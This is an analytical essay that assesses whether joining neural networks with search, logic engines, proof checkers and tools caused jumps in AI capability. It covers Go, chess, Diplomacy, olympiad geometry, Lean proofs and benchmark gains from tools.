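Beginners rank at about 30 kyu, and Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan, 35 grades higher, by 2015. This gives a rough trend of at most 1.25 grades a year. The full single-machine AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone. One grade equals about 230 points, so the lead was about 4.2 grades, or at least 3.3 years of progress at that rate. The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines and was about 5.3 grades ahead, or at least 4.2 years. But progress had slowed before AlphaGo, and if the recent rate was only half a grade a year, the two leads equal about eight and eleven years of progress.

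Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), gives reasons to prefer the lower figures. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go to predict superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Rival programs were also improving quickly with the same components. Facebook's darkforest began as a deep network that chose moves without search, and gained two or three grades in a few months when its developers added tree search. An experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. DeepMind's comparison includes neither. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule", and points out that 15 to 20 people worked on it, far more than on any earlier Go program he knew of.

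The data can't support much more precision. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots the strength of leading programs based on their games against people of known strength, under several rating systems. The hardware also varied, from two-core laptops at one event in 2014 to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs) that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui.

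It is also unclear how much Go's low economic stakes mattered. One question on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* is whether Go would have seen a discontinuity if there had been an economic incentive to play it well. If AI Impacts is right that people put more effort into valuable advances, someone would have spent the money sooner and progress would have come in smaller steps.

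### How much was hardware

Brundage thinks hardware played a critical role. He notes that AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and Silver and colleagues' figures partly bear this out. These versions had 48 ordinary processors and two seconds a move, except the last, which ran on a cluster:

| GPUs | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2181 | 252 |
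| 2 | 2738 | 809 |
| 4 | 2850 | 921 |
| 8 | 2890 | 961 |
| 176 | 3140 | 1,211 |

Most of the lead over Crazy Stone disappears with one GPU, but a second GPU restores most of it. A single GPU probably couldn't evaluate positions fast enough for the 40 parallel searches that depended on it. Going from two GPUs to 176 added 402 points, about a third of the final lead. One machine was enough for the other two-thirds, although it was larger than Crazy Stone's, which had 32 processors and no GPU.

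The effects of hardware and design are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Crazy Stone had no use for a GPU because it had no deep network to run on one. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006 because the methods of the time couldn't use the extra power, which a new form of tree search could do in 2006. Deep networks and the new tree search each let programmers use computing power that was already on sale, so strength could rise faster than one would expect from the hardware or the algorithms alone.

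### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero left out

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, had fewer parts than AlphaGo, which suggests that AlphaGo's success did not depend on combining so many. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list the changes: AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, took only the stones on the board as input, and searched without random playouts. One network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win.

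AlphaGo Zero was also much stronger than earlier versions. DeepMind gave it an Elo rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and 3144 for the one that beat Fan Hui. Grace reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version of May 2017, a lead of about 360 points. AlphaGo's first result therefore began two years of very fast progress, and under AI Impacts' rule the later gains mostly count as part of a new, steeper trend.

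The original AlphaGo lost 713 points without its playouts. Two years later, a better value estimate had made them unnecessary. An ablation shows how much a particular system depends on a part, and that dependence can change when another part improves. In DeepMind's tests, combining the two networks into one added around 600 points by itself.

AlphaGo Zero kept only one network and one search, and it needed both. The network had a rating of 3055 without search, and search added over 2,100 points. Search also improved the network during training, because the network learned to predict the moves the search selected. The next round of search then started from better predictions. The two parts helped each other learn, as CLARION's two levels did, and removing one from the finished program doesn't measure that effect.

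AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In DeepMind's main chess match, it won 155 games against the conventional program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. The small number of losses is weak evidence of dominance, because most top-level chess games are draws. AlphaZero's score was 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Chess programs had gained an average of 57 points a year up to 2007, so this lead equals less than one year of progress at that rate. The two programs also ran on very different hardware.

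Some people think AlphaZero's discontinuity was in the range of games a single method could master, since it mastered three. AI Impacts has not investigated this claim, and questions whether anyone had previously put much effort into widening that range.

### A small network inside Stockfish

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The program already searched tens of millions of positions a second, and it had judged them by rules that people wrote and tuned. A network as large as AlphaZero's would have made the search far slower. Stockfish's network, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and it saves computation because a move changes very little. When a knight moves, one square empties and another fills, so the program adjusts the few sums that involve those squares and reuses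 the rest.

Programmers first used NNUE in shogi. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from evaluations that moderate-depth searches had produced for millions of positions, so it partly condenses the results of those searches.

The new evaluator halved the search speed, but its greater accuracy more than made up for this, as Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. In a 60,000-game test, the version with NNUE won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63%, which equals a gain of 93 Elo points, give or take about two. Tuning the rest of the program around the network raised the rating further. Doggers reports a gain of about 130 points over the previous release in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

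In their notes for version 14, Stockfish's developers reported that it was at least 400 points ahead of a 2016 version, a gain of about 80 points a year. If the jump accounted for 93 of those points, the rest of the gain averaged about 61 a year, and the jump equals 1.5 years of progress. If it accounted for 130, the rest averaged 54 a year, and the jump equals 2.4 years. A user in the TalkChess forum thread *SPCC* guessed at the time that the old version would need about three years to catch up. Later progress was somewhat slower, at about 40 points a year. The developers reported gains of up to 50 points for version 16 in 2023 and up to 46 for version 17 in 2024, though frequent draws make points harder to gain near the top.

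All of these estimates are smaller than the 2008 jump in the Swedish ratings, which involved no neural network. The 2020 jump in the best available chess program was probably even smaller, because engines that joined large networks to search, such as Leela Chess Zero, were already competing with Stockfish. Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish NNUE = +90 Elo* (2020) reports that AllieStein, another neural rival, won a major computer cup that summer.

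For a while Stockfish used both evaluators. A patch in August 2020 applied the network only when the two sides' pieces were fairly balanced and used the old rules otherwise. According to the archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, this added up to 10% more speed and 20 more Elo points. In 2023 the developers removed the old rules, much as AlphaGo's developers had dropped playouts from later versions.

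### Strong play without search

More recent work has reduced the role of search too. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights on ten million chess games and had it choose moves without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. But its training still depended on search, because Stockfish, a chess program that uses search, had labelled the training positions. Programs that search during play are also still far stronger.

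In 2025, John Schultz and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, went further and trained a language model to write out a tree of possible moves, judge them and then choose. The same model could instead guide an ordinary tree search. Both methods clearly improved on the model's unaided play. When the network writes out the search itself, the two can't be removed separately, and the gain from looking ahead doesn't require a symbolic component. This weakens the case that combining different kinds of components matters, but not the case that search does.

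### Cicero

Unlike Go and chess, which are games of pure calculation, the board game Diplomacy depends on negotiation. Seven players compete for control of Europe, talking in private before they all move at once. They can't win without allies, and any ally may be lying. Meta's Cicero (2022) joined a language model to a strategic planner for this game. The planner uses the board and the conversations to predict what every player will do, and chooses Cicero's moves. The language model then writes messages that fit those plans, and filters discard messages that are nonsensical or would damage Cicero's position.

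Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No earlier program had performed nearly as well in the full game with conversation, so there is no series of scores from which to calculate a jump.

Meta's ablations mostly tested Cicero's messages. Human raters found that the messages fitted the board and Cicero's plans better when the language model received both as input. The connection therefore improved the conversation, but the ablations don't show how much it affected Cicero's league score, because Meta didn't enter versions with parts removed in the league.

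Other evidence suggests that Cicero's success came mostly from its planner. Meta had also built planners for a form of Diplomacy without messages, and in a tournament with 62 human participants two of them ranked first and third. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. They found that it consistently outplayed its opponents but was poor at deceiving and persuading them, and concluded that it relied on strategy. The language model may have helped mainly by letting Cicero answer messages, since a player who never answers them has trouble finding allies. In 2025 another group published software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training, so the language part alone no longer scores zero. Nobody has tested these models in the league where Cicero played.

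### The three questions applied to games

| Case | Large against the earlier trend? | From joining the parts? | Best result in the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | About three to eleven years | Partly; deep networks replaced weaker move predictors and evaluators | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017 | Fast in Go, but on an already steep trend; about a year in chess | No; they had fewer parts | Yes |
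| Stockfish with NNUE, 2020 | About 1.5 to three years | Partly; a better evaluator replaced an old one | Yes, by less than its own gain |
| Cicero, 2022 | No earlier trend | Unknown; the planner probably mattered most | First program at this level, but not the best player |

AlphaGo comes closest to passing all three. It made a real frontier jump, and it needed both networks and search to play as well as it did. The second question is the difficult one, because Crazy Stone and its rivals had joined tree search to a much simpler learned predictor of human moves years before AlphaGo. DeepMind used far better networks, added one for judging positions and gave the whole system more computing power. Search made those networks much more useful than they were alone, but the sudden improvement was in the networks themselves.

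## Mathematics systems that join language models to logic engines and proof checkers

In Go and chess, the symbolic component was a search procedure, which can still choose a bad move. In mathematics, it can be a proof checker, a stricter program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Language models produce ideas quickly but make mistakes, which a checker can catch, so the two should work well together. Systems that join them are probably the best modern evidence for a jump. Many of their scores come from problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students try six problems worth seven points each.

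### A language model that adds points to a diagram

Many geometry proofs depend on a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, use a simple triangle like this to explain AlphaGeometry, a system they built at Google DeepMind. A symbolic deduction engine starts from the given facts and applies rules until it can derive nothing new. If it hasn't found a proof, a language model proposes a construction, such as the midpoint D of BC, and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. Triangles ABD and ACD now have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems the two parts take turns for up to 16 rounds, while the system keeps the 512 most promising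 series of constructions.

The engine itself combines two methods. One applies geometric rules, and the other writes facts about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and derives further equalities from them. They exchange results until neither can find anything new.

The engine also produced the language model's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it needed. A proof became an example of a useful construction if it used a point that didn't appear in the theorem's statement. This gave them 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed an added point.

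They tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards that their geometry language could express:

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's algebraic method, the earlier best | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The new engine accounts for four of the 15 problems gained over Wu's method, and the trained language model's constructions account for the other 11. Hand-written heuristics used in place of the language model added only four problems to the engine's score. GPT-4's constructions added only one, so connecting just any language model to the engine wasn't enough.

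The published scores also cover all four combinations of with or without algebra and with or without heuristics. The geometric rules solved 7 problems with neither, 9 with heuristics, 14 with algebra and 18 with both. Adding both gained 11 problems, 2 more than the separate gains of 2 and 7 combined. This interaction is too small to mean much on a test of 30 problems.

AlphaGeometry was fairly robust to cuts in its training and search. It still solved 21 problems with a fifth of its training data, or when it kept only 8 series of constructions instead of 512. It also solved 21 when the language model had trained only on proofs with added points, not on the engine's ordinary deductions. The language model therefore seems to have chosen better points because it had learned what the engine could do with them.

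### Stronger baselines

Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points and tests whether the conclusion follows. Three months after AlphaGeometry appeared, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the method solved 15 of the 30 problems when run with different software. An earlier run had solved 10. The new run used a laptop, and 14 of the 15 problems took less than five seconds each. The software couldn't express four of the other problems, so the method may be able to solve more than 15.

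With the earlier best score at 15 problems, AlphaGeometry's lead falls from 15 to 10. Sinha and colleagues also ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, stopping when either found a proof, and the pair solved 21 problems. The two methods solve different problems without helping each other, so the interaction is 21 − 15 − 14 + 0 = −8. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry in the same way solved 27, slightly above the average gold medallist's 25.9.

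In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested another baseline, which replaced the language model with random points and solved 25 problems. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs assumed without justification that three points lay on a line, so they count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. Their own system, HAGeo, prioritizes points where several lines or circles happen to meet, and it solved 28 problems without any neural component.

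Random points can work because an engine can try many guesses and needs only one to succeed. Suppose one set of added points in a thousand makes a problem solvable. With 4,096 guesses, the number HAGeo made on this test, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − 0.999^4096, or 98%. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, and an engine 20 times slower would have time for only about 205 guesses, which would solve the same problem 19% of the time. A faster engine can therefore raise the score steeply even if neither the guesses nor the way the parts are joined has improved.

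Trinh and colleagues had also tried heuristics, but solved only 18 problems using 250 processors for an hour and a half. Duan and colleagues think the rules were too rigid. One rule, for example, applied only to the midpoints of two segments and always added the same third midpoint.

Duan and colleagues changed both the engine and the source of the points, so their result doesn't isolate the language model's contribution. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by giving one engine points from different sources. The paper uses the 30 problems, a wider set of 95 IMO problems, and the 409 problems that Duan and colleagues had collected, except five that AlphaGeometry's language couldn't express.

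| Source of added points | 30 problems | 95 problems | 409 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo's heuristics, 8,192 tries | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Language model | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Model that also sees the diagram | 29 | 63 | 278 |

The searches differ in size, so small differences in the table aren't reliable. But on the largest set, the heuristics solve 167 more problems than the bare engine, and the best neural version solves 175 more. Using a neural model instead of the heuristics therefore gains at most eight problems.

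The results in the column for 95 problems look very much like what Goertzel's argument requires. The engine alone solves two problems, and a list of added points can't prove anything by itself, but together they solve 59. However, the parts that matter most here are an engine and a source of guesses, and both can be symbolic. Trinh and colleagues also trace work on added constructions back to 1959, so decades passed between the first combination and results at this level.

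AlphaGeometry's lead is hard to express in years of progress. Trinh and colleagues introduced the test themselves, and the best older method had been around for over 40 years, so the earlier trend is almost flat and any gain would equal an enormous number of years at that rate. Few people had been trying to raise the score. AlphaGeometry still improved on the best result in the field, because nobody had run the later baselines as of January 2024. Those baselines make it much less likely that the neural component was essential.

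### What improved in AlphaGeometry2

A year later, AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems that DeepMind had translated from all the IMO geometry questions set between 2000 and 2024. The first version had solved 27. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe improvements to almost every part of the system in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They extended the geometry language to cover 88% of the problems, up from 66%, so 11 of the 50 could be attempted for the first time. They made the engine over 300 times faster, trained larger language models on more data, and let several searches share the facts they had proved.

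They also joined the parts more closely. The original language model saw only the problem and the points added so far. The new one also receives the facts the engine has deduced, the further facts it could deduce if the goal were true, and others that appear to hold in the diagram. Chervonyi and colleagues don't give a separate score for this change. The engine alone improved only from 14 to 16.

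Two other tests suggest that the number and variety of guesses matter more than the quality of each one. After only 250 steps of training, one language model with the engine and an ordinary search could already solve 27 problems, as many as the whole first version. Of the 26 problems that needed added points, the fully trained models solved only two when limited to their single most likely suggestion, nine with 32 varied suggestions, and nearly all with the full search.

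Later systems needed far less training data. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) solved 22 of the 30 problems after training on 100,000 examples. It also reports that merely prompting commercial language models for constructions gave modest gains, similar to those from GPT-4. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an agent that solved 44 of the 50 after training on 13,000 examples, compared with about 300 million for AlphaGeometry2. Most of the problems it missed involve calculations that its deduction engine can't express, so a better language model would help little.

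### Lean and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry's engine handles only geometry, but Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems from most of mathematics and write the proofs as code. Users normally build a proof with tactics, small programs that change what remains to be proved (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). For example, to show that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes that P and Q are both true, another splits the goal into two, and each half follows immediately from the assumption. Lean assembles the result into a complete proof, and a core program called the kernel checks it. A person still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

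Hubert and colleagues' system, AlphaProof, treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. As in AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and guides a tree search, but the moves are tactics. The network also estimates how many more steps the proof will take. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

A theorem prover needs many different theorems to practise on, whereas AlphaZero could start every game from the same position. The team therefore had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were presumably wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because it tried to prove or disprove each statement as written, and Lean could check the answer either way. The main training used the equivalent of one TPU, Google's AI chip, running for about 80,000 days.

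On past IMO problems outside geometry, the trained AlphaProof system solved 33% with two minutes of search on one chip and 44% with twelve hours. Multiplying the search by 360 added about ten percentage points. For harder problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original. With 500 chip-days per problem, this raised the score to 58%. Training had a larger effect than search. The final network solved about 30% with 300 search steps, and earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more steps. Because the network learned from Lean's proof checks, removing Lean from the finished system wouldn't measure Lean's full contribution, just as removing search from AlphaGo Zero wouldn't measure the full contribution of search.

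AlphaProof's lead over earlier systems looks very large. On miniF2F, a test of high-school competition problems, Hubert and colleagues list three systems from before July 2024, which scored 36.6%, 41.0% and 43.4%. AlphaProof scored 96.3% with two minutes of search. The comparison is rough, because they had corrected some of the test's problems, and their published scores may come from a later version than the one that took part in the 2024 IMO. By the time they published, a rival system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had reached 88.9%. On harder university problems, though, AlphaProof scored 27.9% with the same amount of search, compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

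AlphaProof was probably a frontier jump, but the earlier systems on the list had already used language models to write proofs for a checker, and one of them added a tree search. AlphaProof had far more practice problems, much more computing power and a better way of learning from its attempts. As with AlphaGo, the design already existed, and the jump came from training a much stronger network for it.

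### From Lean to ordinary language at the Olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days to solve each of its three. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

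Several of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. The team had Gemini, Google's general language model, generate hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest. Gemini therefore helped AlphaProof with a step that was holding it back, which was finding an answer to prove. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 worked on separate problems, so their combined score was just the sum of the 21 and 7 points they earned separately.

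A year later, general language models did better without Lean. An advanced version of Gemini called Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) says it worked in ordinary language from start to finish. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five. Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, with no tools or internet access. Willison also quotes another researcher, Noam Brown, who says OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on general reasoning.

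Systems that used Lean attempted the same problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs of five problems and that ByteDance's system solved four. The best Lean system therefore only matched the general models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training the open model Nemotron for these contests, describes the same shift from systems that depended on symbolic checking to models that write proofs in ordinary language.

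The general models improved at least as abruptly as any joined system on record. GPT-4 had written no correct proofs for Trinh and colleagues' 30 geometry problems. The evaluation project MathArena gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 13 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems, the highest score among the publicly available models it tested. Within days of that, the two experimental models each scored 35. Proof checkers may have helped to train them, but neither used one during the contest.

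These results also include evidence in favor of joining components, although none of the components was symbolic. Later in July 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a scaffold in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a proof, then repeatedly looked for errors and rewrote it. They reported correct solutions to five of the six problems. A simple arrangement of one model checking itself thus produced a very large system jump, although the comparison isn't quite fair because they had added hints about the method for two of the problems. It was not a frontier jump, since two other systems had already done as well. The result also suggests that a model can do some of a proof checker's job by criticizing its own work.

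### Search guided by a score

In some problems, the goal is to find the best object of a certain kind instead of a proof, and a program can score each attempt automatically. In December 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, which repeatedly gives a language model some of the best programs so far and prompts it to write a better one. An evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it fails and otherwise stores it with its score.

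FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that form a certain pattern. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such triple. For a version of the game with eight features, the largest known cap set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can edit much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best earlier general method, from 1969, needed 49. Across more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. The new records were small improvements, 3% for the cap set and 2% for the multiplications.

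AlphaEvolve's developers tested it with parts removed on two tasks, one of which was the search for faster multiplication. Results got worse when the system always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, when the language model received less background about the problem, and when a small model replaced the mixture of small and large ones. Each part therefore mattered, but the tests don't show whether any part made another more effective.

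Better language models also reduced the amount of search. FunSearch used millions of suggestions from a fairly small model, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands from stronger models. Both still need an evaluator to identify which suggestions set a record.

### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems, and most of the proofs now have Lean versions. A proof is much stronger evidence that joining components increases capability if Lean helped to find it than if Lean only checked it afterwards.

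Two of OpenAI's largest results were checked after the models had found them. In September an internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American reports that Lean certified the proof. According to the account Willison quotes, OpenAI's agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

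The proof of the local smoothing conjecture also came before its Lean version. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, proposes a limit on how strongly waves can stay focused over time, and the key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation. Yang Liang (2026) reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and that the Lean version dates from the next day. OpenAI published both versions.

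Lean made these results much easier to trust, but the mathematical advance seems to have come from the models and the scaffolds that ran them. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in a large scaffold, where they sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in). We can't tell from those totals how far one agent would have got alone with the same amount of computing.

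In October, OpenAI also released a large collection of mathematics, including results that Lean hadn't checked. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the collection to the same internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The model could evidently produce research without a formal proof, but readers then had to check it themselves. Even a Lean proof may cover only part of a result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a December release in which Lean had accepted a proof for one unusual four-dimensional sphere, enough to disprove a well-known conjecture, while the accompanying papers claimed infinitely many.

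Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is harder to classify. In August its language model, Claude, failed to prove the hypothesis but found a weaker new result while trying. The sessions involved about 60 subagents and hundreds of short Python programs, so Claude had plenty of symbolic help with calculations. By Anthropic's account, Claude and a staff member produced the Lean version while two mathematicians examined the argument, so Lean was again used after the discovery.

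That same month Claude also translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took about eleven days according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Only two years earlier, experts had translated even the short statements of Olympiad problems by hand for AlphaProof. Translation had been the missing connection between language models and proof checkers, and it had now improved greatly. But general models had reached gold-medal level before that connection was in place, which suggests that its absence had not been holding them back.

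In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day. Lean probably helped to build the proof, because this one first appeared in Lean, unlike OpenAI's two proofs, and so long an argument would be very hard to keep consistent without checking it along the way. It is less clear how much Lean contributed to the central ideas. A version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed within days, so most of the first version can't have been essential to the argument.

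Alpöge was also part of the joined system. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Dividing the credit properly would require giving the same version of Claude the same problem without Lean, and again without Alpöge. That would be expensive for a problem of this size, and the model could not have access to the published proof.

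## The same model tested with and without tools

Nobody has repeated the work on the Riemann hypothesis without Lean. But AI companies often run the same language model on ordinary tests twice, once with tools and once without. The difference between the two scores is a fairly direct measure of what the tools contribute.

### What happens in a tool call

Suppose a question requires multiplying 48,317 by 9,206. The scaffold sends the model the question, a short description of each tool and the format for requesting one. The model writes a request that names the calculator and gives the two numbers, then stops. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the calculation and adds the result, 444,806,302, to the text the model is working from. The model then continues its answer and can copy the number. Web searches and code work the same way, but the result is a page of text or a program's output.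 A model may make hundreds of such calls before it answers.

Without a calculator, the model has to complete many small steps, and one wrong digit ruins the result. If the multiplication takes 70 steps and the model gets each right 99% of the time, it succeeds 49% of the time. With a calculator, it only has to copy nine digits into the request. If it copies each digit correctly 99.99% of the time, it gets all nine right 99.9% of the time.

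The calculator can improve results on a whole problem, and it adds more percentage points when the other steps are reliable. If a problem also needs five reasoning steps, each 98% reliable, the calculator raises the chance of a right answer from 45% to 90%. If each reasoning step is only 50% reliable, the chance rises from 1.5% to 3%.

Search helps for a different reason. It lets a model look up facts it never learned and can't work out by reasoning longer, such as the population of a particular village. Code helps when a computer can try every possibility, for example to count the whole numbers below a million whose digits add up to 20.

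*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), one of the first such tests with language models, had a model write its solution to a word problem as a short Python program, which Python then ran to get the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, writing programs instead of reasoning in words raised the score of OpenAI's Codex model only from 65.6% to 72.0%. Codex with programs also beat Google's PaLM-540B by 15 percentage points, but that compares two different models. When the researchers put much larger numbers into the same problems, writing programs raised Codex's score from 23.1% to 61.2%. Codex could mostly set up the problems already, and running the programs in Python removed the arithmetic mistakes.

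Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a small model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and the researchers trained it on those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Later that year, *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* reported that GPT-4 scored 42.2% on a test of competition-style mathematics, and 69.7% when it could run code, which roughly triples the odds of a right answer. However, the version that could run code was also an improved GPT-4, so the two models weren't quite the same.

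### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of 27 points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model was trained with an amount of computing C, and a model without the tool would need C′ to do as well as the first model does with it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C. A gain of 5 means that the tool improves the model as much as training it with five times the computing would.

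They applied this to published results for tools, scaffolds and other additions that don't require training a model again from the beginning. Most had a gain above 5, and some above 20. These are their figures for tools and for one scaffold:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | 1 (no gain) to over 20 | About the same |
| WebGPT, a model with a web browser | About 13 | About the same |
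| Retrieval of similar text from a database | About 1 to 43 | Up to 10% more |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 | About 80 times as much |

To compare these figures with earlier jumps, suppose developers use four times as much computing each year to train their best models. A fivefold gain then equals 1.2 years of growth in computing (log 5 / log 4), and a twentyfold gain equals 2.2 years. If training methods are also improving, the gains equal less time.

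The figures are also rougher than they look. The 13 for WebGPT comes from giving it eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing, so it doesn't compare a model with a browser to one without. A version of WebGPT that also chose the best of several answers had a gain above 220 on a test of truthfulness, but Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high figure may mean only that more training hardly helps on that test. AlphaGeometry's lead was hard to express in years for the same reason.

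The gains were also narrower than those from more training, which tends to improve a model at nearly everything. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing to train, on arithmetic and on questions about facts and dates. It was no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

Several scaffolds have no figure for improvement because the model couldn't do the task without them, so they raised its capability from zero. For example, a language model with no way to act in Minecraft can't play it, however much extra training it gets.

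Davidson and colleagues also reproduce tests in which DeepMind built its AlphaCode programming system in stages. Over six additions, mostly changes to how the model learned from examples, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The largest single step was 3.8 points, and three of the six additions slightly lowered the score. These results show no sign of a final part that made the others work.

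### Scores on hard exams

Most recent comparisons use Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. The table also includes a result from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The last column shows the factor by which tools multiplied the odds of a right answer.

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points | Odds multiplied by |
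|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, April 2025 | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 16 |
| o3, April 2025 | Last Exam | 20.3% | 24.9% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Last Exam | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Last Exam | 46.9% | 54.7% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Last Exam | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 1.5 |
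| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Last Exam | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Last Exam | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, August 2026 | Last Exam | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 2.0 |

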